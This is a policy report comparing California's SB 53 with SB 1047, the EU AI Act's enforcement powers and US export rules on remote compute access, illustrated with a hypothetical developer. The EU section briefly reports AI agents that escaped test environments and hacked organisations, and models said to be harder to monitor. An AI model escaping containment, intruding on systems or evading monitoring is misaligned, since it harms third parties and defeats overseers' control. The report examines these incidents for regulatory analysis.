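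SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns. If staff responsible for managing these risks have reasonable cause to believe that Alder's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken SB 53, Alder may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. It must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints with its directors every quarter. If an engineer sues over a dismissal and shows that the complaint contributed to it, Alder must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

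The public will learn about incidents mainly through anonymised summaries, which the Office must send to the legislature and the governor every year from 2027. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Suppose Alder promises in its framework to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model can help someone make nerve agents, and to wait for the results before releasing the model. The laboratory runs late, and Alder releases a new model on 1 June without the results.

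If the promise were voluntary, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that it misled customers or investors. SB 53 requires Alder to "comply with" its framework and makes failing to do so a violation in itself. The Attorney General has to prove that the framework promised the test and that Alder did not wait for it, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. Hiding the missing test could lead to a second violation. The transparency report must describe how far outside evaluators took part, and a materially false statement there is a separate violation unless Alder made it reasonably and in good faith.

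SB 53 also closes part of the gap in whistleblower protection that the California working group had found. A large developer that breaches its own framework now breaks the law, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53's special protections cover only staff who work on risk, but it expressly leaves the general protection in place for everyone else.

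The weakness is that Alder writes its own commitments. If its framework promised only to "consider external testing where appropriate", the release on 1 June would not violate it. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their promises, cautious companies have a good reason to make fewer of them.

Alder can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text does not require publication before the change takes effect, so Alder could apparently drop the promise on 31 May, release the model on 1 June and publish the new framework on 30 June. A court might reject this because the duty is to comply with a *published* framework, but the law is unclear. Either way, Alder would have to explain the change publicly, which a company with a purely voluntary policy can avoid.

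Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is small for Alder, which earns $800 million a year, or $1 million in about 11 hours. If skipping the laboratory test brings the release forward by two weeks and that is worth $3 million to Alder, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court could perhaps count several in the same episode. But the publicity of a lawsuit and the reaction of customers, investors and staff would probably deter Alder more than the fine.

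Developers with revenue of $500 million or less face even less pressure, because SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. The smaller developers must still publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If they don't, the Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 side by side

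The two bills cover much the same subjects. The difference lies in what a company has to do about each.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety document | Protocol designed to meet a duty of reasonable care | Framework describing the developer's own approach |
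| Shutdown capability | Required before training | No duty |
| Security of weights | Reasonable protections | Describe the protections |
| Testing | Assess the model before release and keep replicable records | Summarise assessments made under the framework |
| Release | Barred if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the report is public |
| Internal use | Barred on the same test, with narrow exceptions | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly |
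| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Cluster operators | Check large customers, keep records, be able to shut down their resources | No duties |
| Maximum fine for developers | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to thresholds | State agency could change the FLOP figures | Legislature only, after yearly advice |

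SB 53 covers more than SB 1047 in one respect. If computing became cheap enough for Alder's run to cost $90 million, SB 53 would still apply in full, while SB 1047 would not have applied.

SB 1047 also had ways to check whether a developer's documents were adequate. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the yearly compliance statement to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. It also let the Attorney General demand the unredacted protocol. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies but does not give the Attorney General a right to see them on request, so the office would have to rely on its general powers of investigation.

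### What lawmakers cut in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July, three weeks after the California Report came out. The bill was at its strongest when it left the Assembly's privacy committee later that month.

In its analysis for the hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) argued that disclosure without independent checks was like letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to yearly audits from 2030. The committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, but thought that a firm date would encourage a market for them. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The second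 check would have directly addressed the promise to "consider external testing where appropriate".

The July version defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in revenue. From 2027, the Attorney General could have updated the definition by regulation, but not to include developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. Large developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut their models down, but the bill would not have required them to have that ability. They would also have had to report the theft of model weights even if it hurt no one, and tell the state when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds they had set.

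Amendments of 5 September removed or weakened all of these. They dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, so a developer with $300 million in revenue would owe only the basic report instead of the full set of duties. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions every year, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. Developers now provide confidential summaries of their risk assessments covering internal use of their models, instead of publishing the assessments. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected, according to the committee's September analysis.

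The September version also replaced a scale of maximum penalties with a single cap of $1 million. In July, the maximum had ranged from $10,000 for an unknowing and harmless violation to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous ones, and a company could avoid the smallest fine by correcting a first mistake within 30 days. The new cap cut the maximum for the worst violations to a tenth of its earlier level but raised it a hundredfold for minor ones, such as a late document.

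The Senate accepted the amended bill on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Four explanations for choosing disclosure

Lawmakers may have chosen disclosure because they did not know which safety rules would work. The legislature's findings partly support this explanation. In them, the legislature cited the California Report, noted the need to "track the frontier" of AI research, and acknowledged that dangerous models from smaller companies may require "additional legislation". These are reasons to gather evidence before making stricter rules.

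Uncertainty is a good explanation for leaving out a release ban, but it cannot explain the September cuts. A legislature that wants evidence should want to hear about stolen weights, newly dangerous capabilities and the results of an audit in 2030, and these were among the things it removed.

The governor's veto explains the change of approach better. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, and SB 1047 had won only 48 there. A second bill therefore needed Newsom's signature. He had commissioned the California Report, and the committee describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement it. Anthropic made the same connection in its letter of support, praising disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It is documented that lawmakers designed SB 53 around the governor's report, but only an inference that they would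 have preferred stricter rules if he had been willing to sign them. The inference is a natural one, since both houses had passed such rules a year earlier.

Wiener followed the report from Newsom's working group more closely than Newsom's veto message. Newsom's central complaint about SB 1047 was that it selected models by size, yet SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also adds a revenue test, which the working group had advised against. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the veto message against the bill in July and cited the working group's warning about small developers in September. Newsom signed the bill anyway and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. Perhaps he thought that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, which would be reasonable, since covering a harmless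 model then creates only some paperwork. Size may also never have been his decisive objection. In the veto message he had called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is hardly severe.

Industry opposition has the clearest documentary support, at least as an explanation for the cuts. The committee's September analysis introduces its list of amendments by stating that they were made "to address opposition concerns". The letters show how closely some of them matched. In July, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups made the following requests, among others:

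| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Less specific descriptions of tests and safeguards | Granted |
| Let existing model cards serve as transparency reports | Granted |
| No unchecked power for the Attorney General to redefine who is covered | Granted |
| Do not treat contractors as employees | Granted |
| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | Partly granted, through an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith |
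| Select models by risk, not by the developer's size | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to correct violations | Refused |

On the first request, the groups argued that a company should not be "beholden" to a safeguard it had published if a better one became available. That is a fair worry in a fast-moving field, but the law is enforceable because it holds companies to the safeguards they publish.

Industry pressure does less to explain why Wiener chose disclosure in the first place, because he had chosen it before these letters arrived. Opposition to SB 1047 may have persuaded Newsom to veto it, but his veto message does not show this. The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. They still declined to support SB 53 in September, and Anthropic was the only major frontier developer among its listed supporters.

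### Legal risk and the two constitutional limits

The remaining explanation is that lawmakers feared losing in court. Two parts of the US Constitution are relevant, and each makes a different kind of law easier to defend.

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services. They are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion.

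California had just lost two cases of the stricter kind. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in August 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against a state law that required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in September 2024, the same court ruled against a requirement that large social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Both rulings were preliminary, but the court thought the companies would probably win each case.

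SB 53 also makes companies write about risk. Alder's release date and test scores are facts, but its conclusion that the remaining risk of a chemical attack is acceptable is a judgement. California could reply that Alder is describing the safety of its own product, much closer to a warning on a medicine than to a view on hate speech. That reply seems strong to me for test results and weaker for conclusions about risk. No court had ruled on the question when lawmakers passed the bill.

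Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down raises less of a First Amendment problem, because it doesn't make them say anything. A ban on publishing weights is harder to classify. In 1999 the same appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code could be protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, but people can't read a trillion numbers for ideas the way they can read source code.

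The other limit comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral state law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits. This limit favours disclosure laws over direct rules, because one published report can serve readers in all fifty states. If California instead barred a Texas developer from releasing a model there, the developer might have to block Californian users or hold the model back everywhere.

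Still, SB 1047's rules for developers would probably have survived a Commerce Clause challenge. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. Preventing mass casualties is at least as important a local benefit as the humane treatment of pigs.

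Legal risk therefore gives no clear reason to prefer disclosure, and there is little sign that it determined the law's form. Newsom raised no constitutional objection in his veto message, nor did the committee in its September analysis. The best evidence for a legal motive is indirect. The July version would have made developers publish the reasoning behind their conclusions and behind each decision to release a model, and the final law requires neither. That change is consistent with the working group's advice to ask for facts rather than opinions, but equally consistent with the trade groups' request for shorter reports.

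### Why cloud companies have no duties

Nobody involved seems to have recorded why SB 53 leaves out the customer checks. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as "know your customer" requirements. Its September 2025 analysis summarised them again, along with the fines for operators, but did not explain why the new bill omitted them.

The most likely explanation is that SB 53 was meant to implement the California Report, which proposed no such checks. The committee states this aim, but linking it to the missing checks is an inference. It also does not explain why nobody added the checks back, as the committee did with audits.

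Requiring cloud companies to check their customers would have fitted a disclosure law quite well, because the companies' records could help California find developers that owed it a report. But the requirement would have given the bill new opponents, including some of the largest companies in the state. It also had a weaker link to California than the developers' duties. If a data centre in Virginia rents chips to a company in Texas, it is not obvious how checking the customer benefits California, so the Commerce Clause argument against the requirement is stronger. These are plausible motives for leaving it out, but no public document from 2025 confirms any of them.

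SB 53 deals with computing power in one way, by planning for the state to supply some through CalCompute, a public cluster for startups and researchers. The law creates only a 14-member group to design the cluster and report by January 2027, and even that depends on the legislature providing money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) is therefore inaccurate in describing the law as establishing CalCompute.

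### The case against the design, and the replies

The most damaging criticism is that nobody independent checks what developers report. The Assembly committee made this criticism in July, but the legislature then removed the proposed remedy. Defenders can point to the ban on false statements and to the protection of employees, who know more than an auditor would learn in a short visit. Outsiders can also test a released model against the thresholds its developer has published. These checks are useful, but they work only if someone inside the company is willing to speak or the problem is visible from outside. They help little if Alder's staff sincerely believe that a bad test is sound. SB 53 also omits the safe harbour for independent researchers that the working group had favoured, so Alder could still close the account of someone who tested its claims.

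Critics also object that the law sets no minimum standard. Developers must explain, in the committee's words, "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but even a poor answer complies. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor, defended the bill for requiring companies to be transparent about their approaches instead of prescribing technical standards. It added that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. If so, the law changes little for a careful company. Anthropic replied that competition gives developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes, and that a common legal duty makes this harder. That is a good argument for publication but a weaker one for safety standards, because SB 53 lets a company lower its own standard if it publishes a justification.

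A better reply is that SB 53 leaves the ordinary law of negligence in place, since it expressly preserves other legal duties. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". In 2024 a court would have had almost nothing to compare a developer's precautions with. After several years of published frameworks, it could ask why Alder skipped a test that all its competitors ran. But negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury, and no developer could pay for the worst harms that SB 53 describes.

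The Chamber of Progress, criticizing the design from the other side, argued in July that developers would spend their time planning for speculative misuse, and that even describing what they had redacted could reveal weaknesses to attackers. The first complaint is much weaker against the final law, which requires summaries and puts the main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The second is a real drawback of disclosure, but the law lets developers shorten their explanation of a redaction when the explanation itself would be dangerous.

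Finally, SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release, even when a developer truthfully reports that its model is dangerous. Defenders answer that the report would at least alert a government that has that power, or a legislature that could create it. Legislation could be slow, however. A new California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year, unless two thirds of each house vote to make it urgent, and Alder needs only about three months to train its next model.

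## The European Union: documentation, risk duties and the power to restrict a model, 2024 to 2026

Unlike SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in June 2024, gives a regulator, the European Commission, the power to take a model off the market. Its rules for general-purpose models combine disclosure with duties of conduct. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these developers. (The Act calls a developer a "provider", which should not be confused with a compute provider.)

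### Which models carry the heavier duties

The Act puts light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, lists two ways for a model to qualify. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computation its training used.

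Designation partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a law based on size misses small but dangerous models. The student model that a competitor distilled from Alder's took about a quarter of the training compute in the EU threshold, so the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned what the model could do. The Commission can also change the threshold.

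Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Alder would cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP about nine days into its 94-day training run, and it will know this once it has settled its plans. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, its deadline could therefore pass before training starts. The reason for the rule is that developers have to plan large training runs well in advance, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

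Alder can contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If Alder fails to substantiate this, the heavier duties apply. It would also have to make the argument before it could test the finished model, the same problem as in SB 1047's exemption. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

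### What developers must document and do

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties for all general-purpose models. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give regulators the documentation on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models can skip the documentation for regulators and other companies if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

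Of these documents, only the training-data summary has to be public. SB 53 requires Alder to tell the public much more about catastrophic risk than the Act does, but the Act gives regulators more access to what Alder keeps private.

The duties of conduct apply to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires Alder to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. Alder must also adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

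An honest report that Alder's safeguards often fail could satisfy SB 53, but in the EU it would be evidence that Alder had not mitigated the risk. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, so developers face much the same uncertainty as they would have under SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 is meant to reduce this uncertainty. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and does not change a developer's legal duties, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A developer that meets a harmonised standard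 is legally presumed to comply, but Article 55 does not give the Code the same effect.

Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

Under the safety chapter, each signatory defines its own levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must justify these choices to the AI Office, and it commits not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Alder would therefore still set its own limit on acceptable risk, as it does under SB 53. But it could not write a framework that allowed release regardless of risk, and the Commission could object to the limit it chose.

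### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not enough, the Commission has five formal powers:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines.
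2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The text of Article 92 on ai-act-law.eu allows the Commission to request access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules would also cover weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.
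3. **Require measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding.
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** The Commission can do this "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the text does not expressly require an evaluation first, as it does for the milder step of asking a developer to reduce a risk.
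5. **Impose a fine.** ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

Article 93 describes the measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring them or for giving misleading answers. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent limit is the higher one. Alder could face a fine of up to $24 million, which is 24 times SB 53's maximum for one violation but only about 11 days of revenue. The 7 percent maximum in some news reports applies to other parts of the Act. The power to take Alder's model off the European market is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

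Under these rules, Alder does not need a license or other approval to train or release a model, so the Commission would have to discover a problem and intervene, possibly after release.

### How the Commission has used them

The Commission soon had reason to use its powers. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express).

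The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August. In some, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, it sent the others to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined the informal dialogues. Most of this first round therefore concerned copyright and transparency, not catastrophic risk.

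In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission was also building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Several outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), prematurely described the Commission's questions as an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that investigations were a possible later step. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission had just sent the two companies more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. It also asked how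 the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A stricter reporting duty would not solve that problem, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Independent monitoring or tighter limits on what agents can access might solve it.

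Public accounts up to early December 2026 record no evaluation under Article 92, no order to restrict a model and no fine. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the AI Office may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

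### Models that escape during testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

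This answer lets the Commission demand a report after an escape, but it is a poor basis for preventing one, because if the duties begin only when the model escapes, Alder has no duty under the Act to build a secure test environment beforehand. The Commission's argument is weakest for a model that the developer has never released. It is stronger when the model under test is already on sale, because Article 55 then clearly applies and covers risks from development as well as use.

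The EU's rules may also cover models that a developer uses only internally. The European Commission's FAQ includes models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Alder might meet that test when its engineers use an unreleased model to write the company's software. By contrast, SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

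### No customer checks for cloud companies

The Act's rules for general-purpose models put no duties on compute providers as such. The company that rents chips to Alder does not have to check Alder's identity, count its FLOP or report a large training run to the Commission. Alder remains responsible for protecting the model's physical infrastructure, so it would probably need security guarantees in its rental contract.

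The Commission therefore relies mainly on developers to report their own training runs. It can also learn of an undeclared model from its scientific panel, complaints or whistleblowers. According to Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computation and test results. Cloud companies' billing records could help check the claims about computation.

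### Has European regulation delayed new models?

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules keep new models off the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and UK with the US release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

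| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11 percent | 7 percent |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26 percent | About 15 percent |
| Delays to the model ranked most capable at the time | One: 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

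The UK has similar data protection law but had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, regulators can reduce delays by clarifying rules without weakening them. The AI Act could still cause similar delays, since developers do not yet know what the Commission will accept as adequate mitigation.

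Figueiredo's headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026), is accurate about the past but is weak evidence of the Act's future effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the 96 months in the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The report has not had formal peer review, and public explanations for a delay may not reveal a company's real reasons. The comparison with the United States misses any model that a developer delayed everywhere because of European rules. The number of delays also does not show whether any prevented harm.

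The researchers found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or UK, although developers offered some models only to selected organisations. They report that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. They think American national security policy may now limit European access more than regulation does.

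## Federal rules for cloud providers, 2021 to November 2026

US export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, and for years they did not apply to renting out remote access to a computer. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

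The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently still rent them in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips as new data centres there served Chinese customers. The import figures do not measure how much computing power Chinese companies rented, since smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China.

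From 2021 the federal government tried several times to regulate the rental of computing power. Each attempt was aimed mainly at foreign hackers, foreign armies or Chinese competitors, and none required cloud companies to check whether an American developer was building a model safely.

### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and closing the accounts before investigators could trace them. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added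 a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both the verification and reporting requirements.

The proposal would have required American cloud companies to establish whether each customer was foreign. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and find out who ultimately owned it. They would have had to make their foreign resellers do the same and certify their procedures to the department every year. A company could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. The department could have ordered cloud companies to restrict or close accounts held by particular foreigners, or accounts in countries that were a frequent source of attacks.

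The cloud company would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew of that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later guidance.

The customer details that SB 1047 required cluster operators to collect closely matched those in the 2021 order, including the cryptocurrency wallet. But SB 1047 applied to anyone who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, while the federal identity check applied to foreigners, even those renting a single server. Under the federal check, Alder, as a Californian company, would only have had to satisfy its cloud company that it was American.

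Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that the rule would burden a huge number of small, harmless accounts, while hackers would simply use stolen identities or American front companies. They also expected law-abiding foreign customers to move to providers elsewhere that asked fewer questions, and warned of conflicts with foreign privacy laws. These were good objections to the identity check, which applied to accounts of any size. They are weaker objections to the training reports, which would have covered only a few very large customers. Those reports were difficult for another reason, which is that a cloud company can count a customer's chip-hours but can't see whether the resulting model is good at hacking.

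Biden left office in January 2025 without a final rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that month, which removed the instruction to require training reports but left his own 2021 order in place.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published a much more ambitious export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with a top tier of 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips many others could receive. Cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they met security conditions and accepted limits on where they placed their computing power. Small orders needed no licence, up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per customer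 per year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s.

The rule also controlled the export of a model's weights if the developer had kept them private and had used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. Its purpose was to keep computing power and these models away from rival states, so Alder could have released a dangerous model to the American public without breaking the rule.

Most of the Diffusion Rule's duties were to begin on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months.

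The bureau issued weaker guidance at the same time. It said that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for a Chinese company was a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that saw this sign had to look into it, but the guidance did not require a licence for every such sale.

In January 2026 the government relaxed its controls on direct sales. It began to consider licences for certain chip exports to China case by case instead of refusing them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that, to get a licence, exporters had to make recipients screen their own customers, so that blacklisted companies or those tied to foreign militaries could not use the chips remotely.

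### The Remote Access Security Act

That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use of American chips through cloud services, as it already controls shipments of the chips. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for most of the bureau's rules.

The bill had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale, despite support from both parties and the bureau. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bureau has since issued a rule on remote access without the new legal authority it had asked for.

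### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. (The press release and the rule use "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following a presidential order.) The interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

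The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, for both chips and servers. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon. The bureau decides applications case by case. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, nor does the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

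"Knowledge" means more than certainty. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway:

1. The server maker finds out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether those checks would reveal direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country.
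2. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. It must resolve the doubt before shipping or obtain a licence.
3. If the answers are satisfactory, the server maker can ship without a licence. It must tell the data centre that giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP later would require one.
4. If the data centre later does that, its operator needs the licence.

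The rule also covers access through intermediaries. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, it can apply when a data centre's customer trains models for a restricted company or merely provides models to one. This could affect even Alder. If Alder rented chips from a data centre in Norway and sold a bank in Shanghai access to its finished model, the data centre's operator might need a licence because of a sale it took no part in. It is unclear whether the limit would apply to all of Alder's chips or only to those running the model for the bank.

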